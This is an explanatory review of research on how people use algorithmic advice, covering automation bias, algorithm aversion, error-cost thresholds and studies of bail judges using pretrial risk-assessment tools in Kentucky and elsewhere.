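# How people use algorithmic advice: automation bias, interface design and users' values

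## The basic ideas: scores, advice, reliance and error costs

Decision support is the use of a computer system to inform a decision that a person makes. The system supplies a score, a label, a recommendation or a piece of evidence, and a judge, doctor, caseworker or moderator then decides. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2021) reviews experiments from over 100 papers, on tasks including predicting rearrest, screening reports of child maltreatment, diagnosing disease, approving loans and classifying toxic comments. According to the review, institutions keep a person in such decisions because full automation raises safety, ethical and legal concerns. They add the computer because people working without one can be slow and inaccurate.

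Suppose a moderator at a social media company is reviewing a reported post. Software estimates a probability of 0.40 that the post breaks the company's rules on harassment. This estimate is the score, which researchers also call a prediction. The score alone doesn't determine what should be done about the post. If the company has a rule that every post scoring above 0.30 should come down, applying the rule to this score gives a recommendation to remove the post. If the post stays up until the moderator approves, changes or rejects that recommendation, the company has a human in the loop. If she decides to keep the post, her decision is an override.

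A statistical model produced the score of 0.40, but someone at the company chose the threshold of 0.30. A moderator may think the score is wrong for the post, or she may accept the score and disagree with the threshold.

Research on how people use such advice grew out of two opposite worries. Psychologists who studied aircraft cockpits worried that crews followed their computers too readily, while those who studied forecasting worried that people did not follow algorithms enough. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, trace the second worry to a 1954 book in which Paul Meehl reviewed 20 forecasting studies and concluded that statistical formulas beat human judges. They also cite a later analysis of 136 studies that put the formulas' average advantage at 10%. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2020) cites a survey of 240 firms in which many still did not use algorithms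 for forecasting, although the firms that did made fewer forecasting errors.

### Following wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of checking the available evidence. It produces two kinds of error. A moderator makes a commission error when she acts on wrong advice, such as by removing a harmless post because the system recommends it, when the rest of the thread would have shown that two friends were quoting a film. She makes an omission error when she misses a problem because the aid did not flag it, such as by leaving up a real threat that had no warning label.

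*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports the standard experiment, which compared people on a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes in more detail a study with the same design and matching error rates. In that study, eighty students each flew eight trials of a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, which took most of their attention, while also watching a set of gauges and a map. They had to press the right button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point on the map. There were 100 such events.

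Half the students also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The experimenters set it to miss six events and to give a wrong instruction at six others. They told these students that the aid was not completely reliable but that the gauges and the map were always accurate, so anyone who checked the gauges and the map could catch every failure.

Students who had the aid missed 41% of the six events where it gave no prompt, while students who had never had an aid missed 3%, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65% of the time, which in Skitka's counts is an average of 3.92 commission errors out of a possible six. Only one student made none, and 23% made all six.

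Skitka reports that participants with the aid averaged 88.67 correct responses over all 100 events, compared with 83.68 for those without it, because the aid helped at the 88 events where it worked. The abstract of the 1999 paper states that participants without the aid out-performed those who had it, which is true of the events where the aid failed. At those events, the aid led to errors that hardly occurred without it. Whether the higher total score justifies these errors depends on their consequences, which a simulator experiment cannot establish.

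Students working for course credit may not resemble people whose job is at stake, but there is also evidence that professionals rely too much on automation. Aviation Today describes simulated flights in which pilots received a false engine-fire alert after a reminder that five other indicators of fire were available. Nearly all shut down an engine, although the same pilots answered on a questionnaire afterwards that the alert alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experimental work, covers the related problem of complacency, in which people's attention slackens when several tasks compete for it. It found complacency in both novices and experts, and concluded that simple practice does not cure it.

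Error counts of this sort do not show whether a person failed to look at the contrary evidence or looked at it and followed the aid anyway. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) distinguishes the two cases. In weak automation bias, the user never consults evidence that was easy to reach, as when a moderator does not open the thread. In strong automation bias, the user knows of the evidence and still follows the aid, as when a moderator opens the thread, sees the joke, and removes the post because the aid recommended it. Jovchevski and colleagues regard the weak form as something like negligence and the strong form as misplaced deference, in which the user treats the machine's verdict as more authoritative than her own.

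For the weak form they cite an experiment in which 120 final-year medical students prescribed drugs with simulated software. In the simpler cases, wrong advice raised commission errors by 65.8% and omission errors by 33.3% compared with no advice, partly because the students looked up less of the information that would have exposed the mistake. For the strong form they cite a pathology study in which 28 experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images, alone and then with an AI system. In 67 of 560 assisted estimates, the experts gave up their own assessment for the system's. Twenty-nine of these changes made the estimate better, and the other 38 replaced a correct evaluation with a wrong one.

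Jovchevski and colleagues argue that users overtrust a system when they rely on it more than its performance warrants, regardless of how confident they are in their own judgment. They are answering the objection that deference might be reasonable rather than biased, for example when a pathologist is unsure of her own eye and has seen the system do well. They imagine a loan officer who thinks an applicant with irregular gig-economy income is probably creditworthy, and knows that the scoring system has handled few such applicants, but still defers to its "high-risk" label.

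The reply is convincing for the loan officer, who has a specific reason to distrust the score in this case. It is weaker for the pathologists, who made 29 changes for the better and 38 for the worse. It is hard to see how any of them could have known beforehand whether a change would be for the better. A trust game cited in the same paper is better evidence for the strong form. Players first judged from the record whether a partner would cooperate. Among those who thought the partner very likely to refuse, 6% cooperated without advice, and 44% cooperated when encouraged to by advice labelled as AI-generated. Advice labelled as an expert's had no significant effect.

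### Rejecting good advice

Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject or discount an algorithm's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. Dietvorst and colleagues, who popularised the term, attributed it to seeing the algorithm make a mistake.

In the first of their five studies, 361 people played a business-school admissions officer. They used eight facts about a real former applicant, such as test scores and work experience, to forecast how well the student had done relative to classmates. A statistical model made the same forecasts from the same facts. Some participants first saw the model's forecasts for 15 applicants, with the true result after each one. Some made 15 forecasts of their own with the same feedback, some saw the model's forecasts alongside their own, and a control group did none of this. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for the model's next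 ten forecasts or their own, earning a dollar for each forecast within five percentiles of the true result.

Participants in every group would have earned more by betting on the model, an average of $1.78 against $1.38 for their own forecasts. Yet people who had seen the model perform chose it less often than people who had not. This happened in all four studies that varied whether people saw it perform. Two studies used a different task, ranking American states by number of airline passengers, in which the human forecasters' average error was nearly double the model's. Across the five studies, 741 people saw both the model and a human forecaster perform. The model did better for 610 of them, and this group was still among the least likely to bet on it. In one of the smaller studies, the drop was not statistically significant when only people who had seen the model do better were counted,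 but a replication with 1,036 people found it again.

In the first study, participants who had watched the model make forecasts were less confident in it than the control group was (an average of 2.49 versus 3.04 on a five-point scale). But watching their own forecasts miss did not significantly lower participants' confidence in themselves.

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found something that looks like a contradiction. Their experiments use a measure that will recur, the weight of advice. A person gives a first estimate, sees the advice, and gives a final estimate:

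weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

Suppose a moderator guesses that 40 out of 100 readers would call a comment toxic. The system predicts 80, and she revises her answer to 50. She has moved 10 of the 40 points toward the advice, so the weight she gave it is 10/40, or 0.25. A weight of 0 would mean she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 would mean she adopted it. Some people move away from the advice or overshoot it, which gives weights below 0 or above 1 that Logg and colleagues reset to 0 or 1. If the first estimate already equals the advice, the weight is undefined because the formula divides by zero.

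In their first experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph and then received the advice "163 pounds", one pound below his true weight. Half the participants read that the number came from an algorithm, and half read that it was the average guess of earlier participants. Both descriptions were true because the algorithm simply took the average. Weight of advice averaged 0.45 under the algorithm label and 0.30 under the human one. People also preferred algorithmic advice when forecasting song rankings and romantic attraction. The team asked other researchers to predict the result, and they predicted the reverse.

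The two sets of findings are compatible because they involve different comparisons. The participants who liked algorithmic advice had not seen the algorithm fail, and the alternative was advice from other people. As Logg and colleagues point out, even in the 2015 experiments the control groups chose the model more often than the human. The preference for algorithms in their own studies was weaker when people had to choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own. It was also weaker among experienced national security forecasters, who gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did and were less accurate as a result. Working moderators and judges are closer to the conditions in which people favour algorithms less, because they have professional opinions of their own, use the tool every day and will eventually see it make a serious mistake.

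### Why agreement rates mislead

Both faults are departures from appropriate reliance, which *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) describes as relying on automation when its information is accurate and not otherwise. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) called relying on automation too much "misuse" and neglecting it "disuse". Appropriate reliance is hard to measure. Institutions can easily count how often their staff agree with the system, but a high rate doesn't necessarily mean blind obedience, nor a lower one independent thought.

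A user who is good at spotting an aid's errors can still do worse than one who always agrees with it. For example, if an aid gives yes-or-no answers and is right in 90 of 100 cases, a user who always agrees gets 90 right. A colleague overrides the aid 15 times and catches 5 of its 10 errors. This takes skill, since overriding 15 cases at random would catch only one or two. But her other 10 overrides reject correct advice, so she gains 5 cases, loses 10 and gets 85 right.

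| Overrides | Aid's errors caught | Correct advice rejected | Agreement rate | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 90 |
| 15 | 0 | 15 | 85% | 75 |
| 15 | 5 | 10 | 85% | 85 |
| 15 | 10 | 5 | 85% | 95 |

The same agreement rate of 85% is compatible with anywhere from 75 to 95 correct decisions. In general, the user's score is 90, plus twice the number of errors she catches, minus the number of her overrides, so overriding improves her score only if more than half of her overrides are right. That is hard to do with an aid this accurate. This is one reason complementarity, where a person and a system together decide better than either alone, is harder to achieve than it sounds.

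The user who always agrees scores 90 whether she checks every case or none, so her score is no evidence that she is free of automation bias. To tell whether she is, an observer needs to know which advice was wrong and what she did in those cases.

Counting correct decisions also treats every error as equally bad. Suppose the 5 errors that the sceptical user caught were threats the aid had missed, and the 10 she introduced were wrongful removals of ordinary posts. If a missed threat is three times as bad as a wrongful removal, she prevented 15 units of harm and caused 10. By this measure, she did better than the colleague who scored 90.

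### The decision threshold

How a person ranks the two errors determines what she should do with a given score. Let p be the probability that a post breaks the rules, c_wrong the cost of removing a post that was acceptable, and c_miss the cost of leaving up one that was not. Correct decisions cost nothing. If the moderator removes the post, she is mistaken with probability 1 − p, and the expected cost is (1 − p) × c_wrong. If she leaves it, the expected cost is p × c_miss. Removal is the cheaper course when

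(1 − p) × c_wrong < p × c_miss

and rearranging this for p gives

p > c_wrong / (c_wrong + c_miss).

The right-hand side is the decision threshold, the probability above which she should act. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two error costs. If the errors are equally bad, it is 0.50.

Two moderators can disagree about whether to remove the post that scored 0.40 because they weigh errors differently. One thinks a missed violation is three times as bad as a wrongful removal, perhaps because she has seen what harassment does to its targets. Her threshold is 1/(1 + 3), or 0.25, so she removes the post. Her colleague worries more about silencing people who have done nothing wrong, and thinks a wrongful removal is twice as bad as a missed violation. His threshold is 2/(2 + 1), or about 0.67, so he leaves the post up. Both read the same text and accepted the same score, and a more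 accurate score for this post would not show that either had reasoned badly.

The company's cut-off of 0.30 is also a threshold. It suits someone who thinks a miss is a little more than twice as bad as a wrongful removal, even if nobody at the company wrote that judgement down. When the second moderator overrides the recommendation to remove, he may trust the algorithm's estimate but disagree with the company about how bad each error is, in which case he isn't averse to the algorithm. A different moderator might agree with the company about the errors but override because the thread has convinced her that the true probability is nearer 0.10, and her override would look the same as his in the log.

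The rule depends on the scores being calibrated, which means, for example, that about 40 in 100 posts that score 0.40 really break the rules. If only 20 in 100 do, the moderator with the threshold of 0.25 is removing posts that she should keep by her own standards.

### How advice changes a decision

Advice can change a person's decision by changing what she believes, how serious she thinks an error would be, or how much effort she puts into the case.

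Designers usually intend advice to affect decisions by changing the user's beliefs. Suppose the moderator puts the probability of a violation at 0.20 before seeing a score of 0.60, then revises her estimate to 0.30. Her weight of advice is 0.25. This modest revision leads her to remove the post instead of keeping it if her threshold for removal is 0.25, but doesn't change her decision if the threshold is 0.67. How far she moves depends on how much she trusts the system. It may also depend on whom the post is about, because people may follow advice more readily when it fits what they already believe about a person or group, a pattern called selective adherence.

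A recommendation can also change the perceived cost of errors without changing beliefs. If the moderator keeps a post that the system recommended removing, and it turns out to be a real threat, there is a record that she overruled the system. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom did not think risk-assessment tools were particularly reliable predictors but preferred to use them because the tools lowered the personal and professional risk of their decisions. Fear of blame adds to c_miss, which lowers the threshold. The moderator who counts a wrongful removal as 2 and a miss as 1 has a threshold of 0.67. If the prospect of an inquiry raises the miss to 4, his threshold falls to 0.33 and he removes the post that scored 0.40, although his estimate of it has not changed. Jovchevski and colleagues do not count this as automation bias, since it comes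 from the institution's incentives and not from misplaced trust, but the record of decisions would again look the same.

Effort works differently, because a person who saves it may never form her own estimate. Accepting a recommendation takes a second, while opening a thread and working out its slang takes minutes. Romeo and Conti report from earlier reviews that people are more likely to trust an automated system too much when its output is harder to verify. The flight experiment suggests that people can rely on a machine too much even without overestimating its accuracy. The aid's instructions were correct 94% of the time, and the students' average estimate was only about 82%, yet they still followed most of its wrong instructions. Students who felt that the aid let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds.

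Some designs, known as cognitive forcing, make users think before they can accept advice, for example by having them record their own answer first. Asking users to be more careful seems to help less. In a second experiment, Skitka had 144 students do the flight task, alone or in pairs, and tried several remedies. Adding a second crew member made no difference to either kind of error, and neither did showing the word "Verify" beside each instruction on the screen. Telling students that they must check the aid's instructions did not reliably help. Explaining the two kinds of error in advance reduced commission errors to an average of 2.59 out of six, from 3.84 under the ordinary training, but did not reduce omission errors.

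## Bail judges: adding a recommendation to a score, and overruling it

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides the terms on which the defendant may leave jail before trial. The judge can accept a signed promise to return to court or demand a deposit, known as money bail. Defendants who cannot raise it stay in jail. The legal purpose of bail is to bring defendants back to court and to protect the public in the meantime. Judges often decide in minutes, but the consequences can be severe for people who have not been convicted. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes a man who faced drug, gun and traffic charges in Kentucky in 2018, could not pay bail of $7,500, and spent 83 days in jail before his trial.

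Many courts give judges a tool that estimates the risk of pretrial misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest before the case ends. Courts usually introduce a tool's scores and recommendations together, so it is hard to tell which changed judges' decisions. In Kentucky, however, judges already had risk scores when the state added a recommendation in June 2011. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) uses records of about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013 to estimate the effect of the recommendation alone.

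### Kentucky's recommendation

Kentucky's tool was a checklist of twelve yes-or-no questions. A new charge while another case was pending added 7 points, far more than any other answer, and a history of drug or alcohol abuse added 2. A total of 0 to 5 points counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high. Within a day of the defendant's arrival at the jail, a court officer phoned a judge and described the arrest and the defendant. The officer could mention the risk level but did not give the judge the points.

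A law, House Bill 463, kept this formula and added a recommendation based on its results. It advised judges not to require money bail from defendants at low or moderate risk, and made no recommendation for those at high risk. A judge who wanted to override the recommendation had to give the officer a reason, but a few words such as "flight risk" were enough.

About 90% of cases fell into the low and moderate levels, but before the law, judges had set bail without money in only about a third of cases. Albright calculates that a recommendation matching the judges' existing practice would have covered scores below 4 points, whereas the law's covered scores below 14. The legislature chose its threshold because it wanted fewer people in jail, not because the risk scores required it.

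### Measuring the effect

Bail decisions may have changed after June 2011 for reasons other than the recommendation, such as a general wish to empty crowded jails. Albright therefore used high-risk cases, which carried no recommendation before or after that date, as a comparison group. She measured how much more common lenient decisions, meaning bail without money, became in each group, and attributed the extra rise in the other cases to the recommendation. Economists call this method differences-in-differences. By this estimate, the recommendation raised the share of lenient decisions by 15 percentage points from a starting level of 31%, an increase of about half.

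The method works only if the two groups would have followed parallel trends without the law. Albright found no sign that they were diverging beforehand, but she had less than three months of earlier decisions because Kentucky had changed its scoring formula in March 2011. The law was also about 150 pages long and, among other changes, required police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offences. That would have changed the mix of defendants who came before judges, so she dropped those offences from the data.

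The share of lenient decisions rose at every score from 0 to 13. For defendants with a score of 0, it rose by 14.8 percentage points from 60%. For those with a score of 13, it rose by 10.1 percentage points from 18%, a much larger proportional increase.

Albright's other method, differences-in-discontinuities, compares defendants near the boundary between moderate and high risk. A defendant with 13 points is hardly safer than one with 14, but after June 2011 only the one with 13 carried a recommendation for leniency. Lenient bail was then 12.7 percentage points more common just below the boundary than just above it. The recommendation doesn't explain all of this gap, because the judge also heard "moderate" for one defendant and "high" for the other, and defendants just above the boundary were more likely to have a felony record. Both differences existed before the law, when the gap was already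 6.5 points. Subtracting the earlier gap leaves 6.2 points, an increase of about 40% over the 16% rate of lenient bail in cases with 14 points.

These estimates are upper limits because the law also required officers and judges to discuss the risk level, which had been optional. If an officer had not been mentioning it before, the judge started receiving the prediction and the recommendation together, and both methods would include the prediction's effect in the estimate for the recommendation.

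Albright examined the boundary between low and moderate risk to find out how often judges had been using the levels. The label changes at that boundary, but the recommendation does not, because the law recommended leniency on both sides.

| Boundary | What differs across it | Jump in lenient bail before the law | Jump after the law | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low to moderate (5 to 6 points) | Risk label | 7.9 points | 9.9 points | 2.0 points |
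| Moderate to high (13 to 14 points) | Risk label, share with a felony record and, after the law, the recommendation | 6.5 points | 12.7 points | 6.2 points |

The label had an effect of 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 points after it, when every judge heard the label. If the judges who had not been hearing it would have reacted like the others, then judges were using the label in about 80% of cases (7.9/9.9) before the law.

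In the remaining 20%, the law brought the label as well as the recommendation. Let L be the effect of hearing "moderate" instead of "high" for a defendant at the upper boundary. The effect of the recommendation alone is then

6.2 − 0.20 × L.

Albright can also set an upper limit on L. The 6.5-point jump before the law was 0.80 × L plus the effect of the felony records. If felony records do not make judges more lenient, L is at most 6.5/0.80, or about 8.1. The effect of the recommendation is therefore between 4.6 and 6.2 points, an increase in lenient bail of roughly 30-40%.

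This range applies to cases close to the boundary, so it does not correct the 50% figure, which covers all low- and moderate-risk cases. Correcting that figure would require knowing how judges react to hearing any risk level rather than none, which Albright could not estimate. The range also assumes that judges used the labels equally often at both boundaries, and it leaves out sampling error, which is considerable for the short period before the law.

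Her other check avoids most of this arithmetic. It covers defendants arrested for a misdemeanour (a minor offence) who had no risk factors, about 7% of cases. A judge hears within moments that such a person has no record, so the words "low risk" add almost nothing. Lenient bail still became 14 to 15 percentage points more common for them after the law, up from 66%, and new information about the defendants is unlikely to explain the increase.

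Albright points to two other studies in which official advice changed decisions. Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012) found that recommendations from sentencing guidelines shifted sentences even when arithmetic mistakes had made the recommendations too high or too low. Hausman (2024) found that release rates in American immigration detention fell by half after the authorities removed release recommendations from their risk tool, though the tool's predictions changed at the same time.

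### Information or protection from blame

Albright compares two explanations of why a recommendation might matter to a judge who already knows the risk level. The first is that recommendations work only by changing judges' predictions. If so, the recommendation in Kentucky should have changed nothing, because it followed mechanically from a risk level that was already available. The second is that a recommendation makes mistakes less damaging to the judge, because whoever wrote it takes part of the blame for a bad outcome.

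Her model of the second explanation assumes that the public can see some of a judge's mistakes but not others. If a judge releases someone without money bail and that person commits a crime, the decision looks like an error. If the judge requires money bail and the defendant stays in jail, nobody can show that the defendant would have behaved well. If the defendant pays, is released and then commits a crime, the judge seems to have been right to be strict.

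Let p be the probability of misconduct after lenient bail, q the probability that money bail keeps the defendant in jail, c_jail the cost the judge attaches to jailing someone, and c_blame the cost to the judge of a visible mistake. Money bail costs the judge q × c_jail on average, and lenient bail costs p × c_blame. The judge requires money when

p > (q × c_jail) / c_blame.

Suppose that money bail keeps half of defendants in jail, and that a visible mistake is twice as bad for the judge as jailing someone (c_blame = 2). The judge then requires money from anyone whose risk is above 0.5/2, or 0.25. If the recommendation lets the judge say that the legislature advised release, and this reduces c_blame to 1.25, the threshold rises to 0.5/1.25, or 0.40. A defendant with a risk of 0.30 now goes home without paying, although the judge's estimate of the risk has not changed. There is no recommendation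 for high-risk defendants, so their treatment should not change.

The Kentucky figures fit this second pattern. Judges set lenient bail more often where the recommendation applied, even for people they already knew to be low risk. Where it did not apply, the rate barely changed.

A modified version of the first explanation may still be right, however. Judges heard "moderate", which is a rank, not a probability. When the legislature declared that moderate-risk defendants should go free without paying, some judges may have concluded that "moderate" was safer than they had thought. Albright's model leaves out such a change in prediction. This explanation is plausible for defendants with 10 or 13 points but weak for those with a minor charge and no risk factors.

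Avoiding blame is only one of the motives that a recommendation can affect. Judges who departed from Kentucky's recommendation had to make the small effort of stating a reason. Some may also have thought that they owed the legislature deference, regardless of blame. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) offers a more general model in which people treat a recommendation as the default action and are reluctant to deviate from it. All of these motives would make judges more lenient in the same cases, so they can't be distinguished using Albright's data. The data are good evidence that the recommendation changed something other than judges' predictions, but the evidence that it changed their liability is anecdotal. A sharper test would compare judges who have more to fear from bad publicity with judges who have less.

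### When judges overrule the tool

Kentucky's judges moved towards the recommendation, but many still overrode it, and Albright's estimates do not show whether they were right to. This is difficult to learn from court records because they show only what defendants did after being released. If a judge releases someone the tool rated as high risk, the records eventually show whether that person came back to court and stayed out of trouble, but if a judge detains someone the tool would have released, nobody learns what that person would have done.

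*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. For each defendant, the judge received a recommendation and two risk scores from 1 to 6, one for missed court dates and one for new arrests. The tool recommended detention for anyone who scored 6 for new arrests, about 16% of cases, and release for everyone else. Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain.

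The judges did respond to the tool. Release rates dropped by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where its recommendation switched from release to detention. Like the jump in Kentucky after the law, this drop combines the effect of a worse score with that of the recommendation.

Angelova and colleagues wanted to measure how well judges identified risky defendants, separately from how strict they were. If a judge releases 80 of every 100 defendants, the fair comparison is with the tool releasing the 80 with the lowest scores. Both release the same number, so if misconduct is more common among the judge's 80, the judge was worse than the tool at choosing whom to release. A judge who followed the tool's ranking but used a stricter or more lenient threshold would do exactly as well as the tool.

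Some of the tool's 80 will be people whom the judge detained, so how they would have behaved if released is unknown. To estimate this, the researchers relied on the court's rota, which assigned cases to judges more or less at random within each shift. Each judge therefore saw a similar mix of defendants, but the share released ranged from just over 70% to more than 95%, depending on the judge.

If one judge released everyone with a score up to some level, the misconduct rate in that judge's cases would be a good estimate for all defendants with those scores, including those whom other judges detained. Where no judge had released everyone in the range, the researchers plotted the misconduct rate in each judge's cases against the judge's release rate, drew a line through the points and extended it to a release rate of 100%. They repeated this for a series of score levels. They estimated that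 14.7% of all defendants would commit misconduct if all were released, and 13.8% of those whom the tool recommended for release.

Without the rota, the researchers could only have assumed the best or the worst about everyone in jail, and the share of judges doing worse than the tool could have been anywhere from 0% to 98%.

In a working paper, Angelova and colleagues estimated that 90% of judges did worse than the tool when they used their discretion, and 10% did better. On average, the judges' choices raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points compared with the tool at the same release rates. The version published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025 has the same 90% and 10% figures. In the working paper, they also estimated that 69% of judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random. The standard error is 14 points,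 so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to nearly all.

Judges released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those committed misconduct, which is about 13.2 of every 100 defendants. If everyone had been released, the estimate is 14.7 of every 100. The 17 people in jail therefore account for only 1.5 of the expected cases, a rate of about 9%. On these figures, the people the judges jailed were less likely to commit misconduct than the people they released. But the 9% is sensitive to how the line was extended, because an error of one percentage point in the 14.7% would change it by about six points. The broader finding that most judges did worse than the tool is more reliable, because it held when the researchers extended the line in other ways and when they counted only new arrests or only missed court dates.

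The result also held when they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society. This check matters because a judge who worries mostly about violence might tolerate more missed court dates. Such a comparison is unusually fair in this city because judges there must by law consider only the risk of misconduct. They can't justify an override by citing another lawful aim, as a judge passing sentence could.

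### What the better judges did

The more accurate judges overrode the tool about as often as the others, and for defendants with similar scores and criminal records. A career in law enforcement was the only trait that significantly predicted accuracy, with former police officers about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the more accurate group. Experience, sex, race, political affiliation and a background as a prosecutor did not significantly predict it. Judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second half too, so the difference in skill was not just luck.

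For these comparisons, Angelova and colleagues split the judges into those with at least a 90% probability of being worse than the tool and all the others. The more accurate group therefore includes more than just the 10% who beat the tool, and the differences between the groups are suggestive.

More and less accurate judges differed mainly in how they used facts that the tool leaves out. Less accurate judges were more likely to detain people who had an address in another state or no telephone number, though neither fact predicted misconduct well. They gave too little weight to facts that did predict it, such as a warning from the pretrial officer that the defendant might harm someone. At the same risk score, they also set money bail about 10 percentage points more often, though the report had no information about what a defendant could afford. The more accurate judges made more use of drug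 or alcohol treatment, supervision and orders to keep away from victims.

Judges also differed in how they reacted to shocking cases. Sometimes a judge heard the case of someone accused of a homicide, rape or other serious violent crime while on pretrial release, usually after a different judge had released that person. Over the next four shifts, the less accurate judges' release rate fell by about 5.6 percentage points, while the more accurate judges' rate did not change significantly. Angelova and colleagues interpret this as an overreaction to a vivid event that provides almost no information about the next defendant. Albright suggests that it could also reflect fear of blame, since a lenient decision is riskier for a judge when the public is already angry. If so, some apparently poor judgement may be an attempt by judges to protect themselves.

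The judges' poor accuracy does not seem to come from a willingness to accept more misconduct in order to treat white and non-white defendants more equally. About a third of judges produced smaller racial gaps than the tool among defendants with the same potential for misconduct, but these tended to be the more accurate judges.

Ordering all judges to override less would improve the decisions of most judges in this city but worsen those of the best. Exempting the best judges would be difficult, because Angelova and colleagues consider their estimates for individual judges too imprecise to show reliably who the best are.

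Judges also vary widely in how often they follow a tool. In *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment*, a RAND study, Anwar, Engberg and colleagues (2024) found that 15% of judges followed release recommendations less than 40% of the time, while 22% followed them more than 70% of the time. Judges often departed from the advice because they penalised defendants more than the tool did for their criminal history or the seriousness of the charge. A judge's age, previous occupation and district helped to predict how often the judge followed the tool, but the judges' observed characteristics left half of the variation unexplained.

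Judges who followed the recommendations at a high rate released more than three times as many defendants as judges who followed them at a low rate, but Anwar and colleagues found no difference in reoffending between the defendants assigned to the two groups. If the groups saw similar defendants, the stricter judges were jailing many people without making the public safer.

### A randomised trial and the cost of errors

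The studies so far draw on changes in the law or on the assignment of judges. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, that randomised the advice itself. It tested the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used tool that scores defendants on nine factors taken from their age and criminal history. Court staff gave the judge a printout with the scores and a recommendation only if the case number was even.

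The preliminary results cover 1,891 people. Without the printout, judges released 705 of 943 defendants (74.8%) on a signature bond, a promise to return that requires no payment. With it, they released 705 of 948 (74.4%) this way. Rates of missed court dates and new arrests were also almost the same. The same judges handled both kinds of case, so habits learned from the printouts could in principle have carried over to the cases without them. Imai and colleagues assume this did not happen and report some evidence for that assumption.

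The average effect could be zero even if the printout improved decisions, by making judges more lenient with safe defendants and stricter with dangerous ones. The researchers therefore sorted defendants into those who would behave well whatever the judge decided (safe), those whom cash bail would stop from offending or missing court (preventable), and those who would do so regardless (risky). Nobody can observe a person's type, so the researchers estimated the probability of each type from the person's record. They found little overall effect on any of the types. There were hints that the printout made judges more lenient with women at every level of risk, and stricter with men who posed a risk of violence. It seemed to widen the existing gap between the sexes and had no clear effect on racial differences.

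Imai and colleagues then asked whether the tool's recommendations were any good, and the answer turned out to depend on how bad each kind of error is. They assign a value of 1 to avoiding misconduct with the mildest decision that will do it. They subtract c_harsh when the decision is harsher than it needed to be, and a decision too lenient to prevent misconduct scores −c_miss. Risky defendants offend under a signature bond or cash bail alike, so they make no difference to the choice. Cash bail is better than a signature bond when

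P × (1 + c_miss) > S × c_harsh,

where P is the probability that the defendant is preventable and S the probability that the defendant is safe.

For missed court dates, the researchers estimated that 67% of defendants were safe, 13% were preventable (a small or large cash bond would keep them from missing court), and 20% were risky. If a defendant has exactly these probabilities and needless harshness has a weight of 1, cash bail is the better choice only if 0.13 × (1 + c_miss) is greater than 0.67, so c_miss has to be more than about 4. Someone who thinks a missed court date is twice as bad as needless bail should choose the signature bond, and someone who thinks it is ten times as bad should require cash.

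Across the whole sample, a signature bond was best for the vast majority of defendants unless misconduct was weighted much more heavily than needless harshness. This held even for defendants for whom the tool recommended cash bail, which suggests that its recommendations carried only a little information. Over the same range of weights, the judges' own decisions were better than the recommendations, whether or not the judges had seen the printout, but the ranking changes if misconduct is given enough weight. These estimates assume that the recorded facts capture what judges knew about risk, although the judges also had a police account of each arrest and sometimes heard about the defendant's job and family. Moderate departures from this assumption gave broadly similar results.

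The two studies measure different things, so they don't necessarily conflict, even though the Dane County judges appear to have done better than their tool and most of the mid-Atlantic judges worse than theirs. Angelova and colleagues held the number of releases fixed and asked who was better at ranking defendants by risk. Imai and colleagues let the number vary, so a recommendation could score worse simply because it was too strict. The Dane County tool might have ranked defendants well and still given bad advice by the standards of someone who dislikes needless bail.

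That is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Greiner, one of the Dane County researchers, later co-wrote *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael and Greiner, 2024), on a randomised trial of a pretrial tool. The paper found that the recommendations did not make judges' decisions about cash bail more accurate, and that replacing the judge with the risk score or a large language model made them less accurate. Tools and judges vary in quality, so a result from one court may not hold in another.

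Small effects like Dane County's seem to be common. Dyevre (2026) reviewed the research in *Man and machine* and concluded that such tools have changed judges' pretrial and sentencing decisions little, if at all. Local conditions probably explain part of Kentucky's large effect. Judges there had been requiring money bail in about two-thirds of cases, so they had more room to become lenient than Dane County's judges, who were already releasing three-quarters of defendants on a signature. Kentucky's legislature also set the recommendation and required judges to give a reason for rejecting it, whereas Dane County's judges could ignore the printout without explanation.

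### What judges say about their reasons

Judges' own accounts suggest that they follow or ignore scores for reasons that have little to do with accuracy, some of them political. Albright cites reporting from New York City, where judges routinely gave themselves cover for leniency by saying in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. She also describes a Milwaukee prosecutor who faced calls for his removal after his office sought low bail for a man who went on to kill. One complaint was that the bail was too low for the man's risk assessment. Fear of similar criticism may make officials stricter when a tool recommends detention than they would be with no tool.

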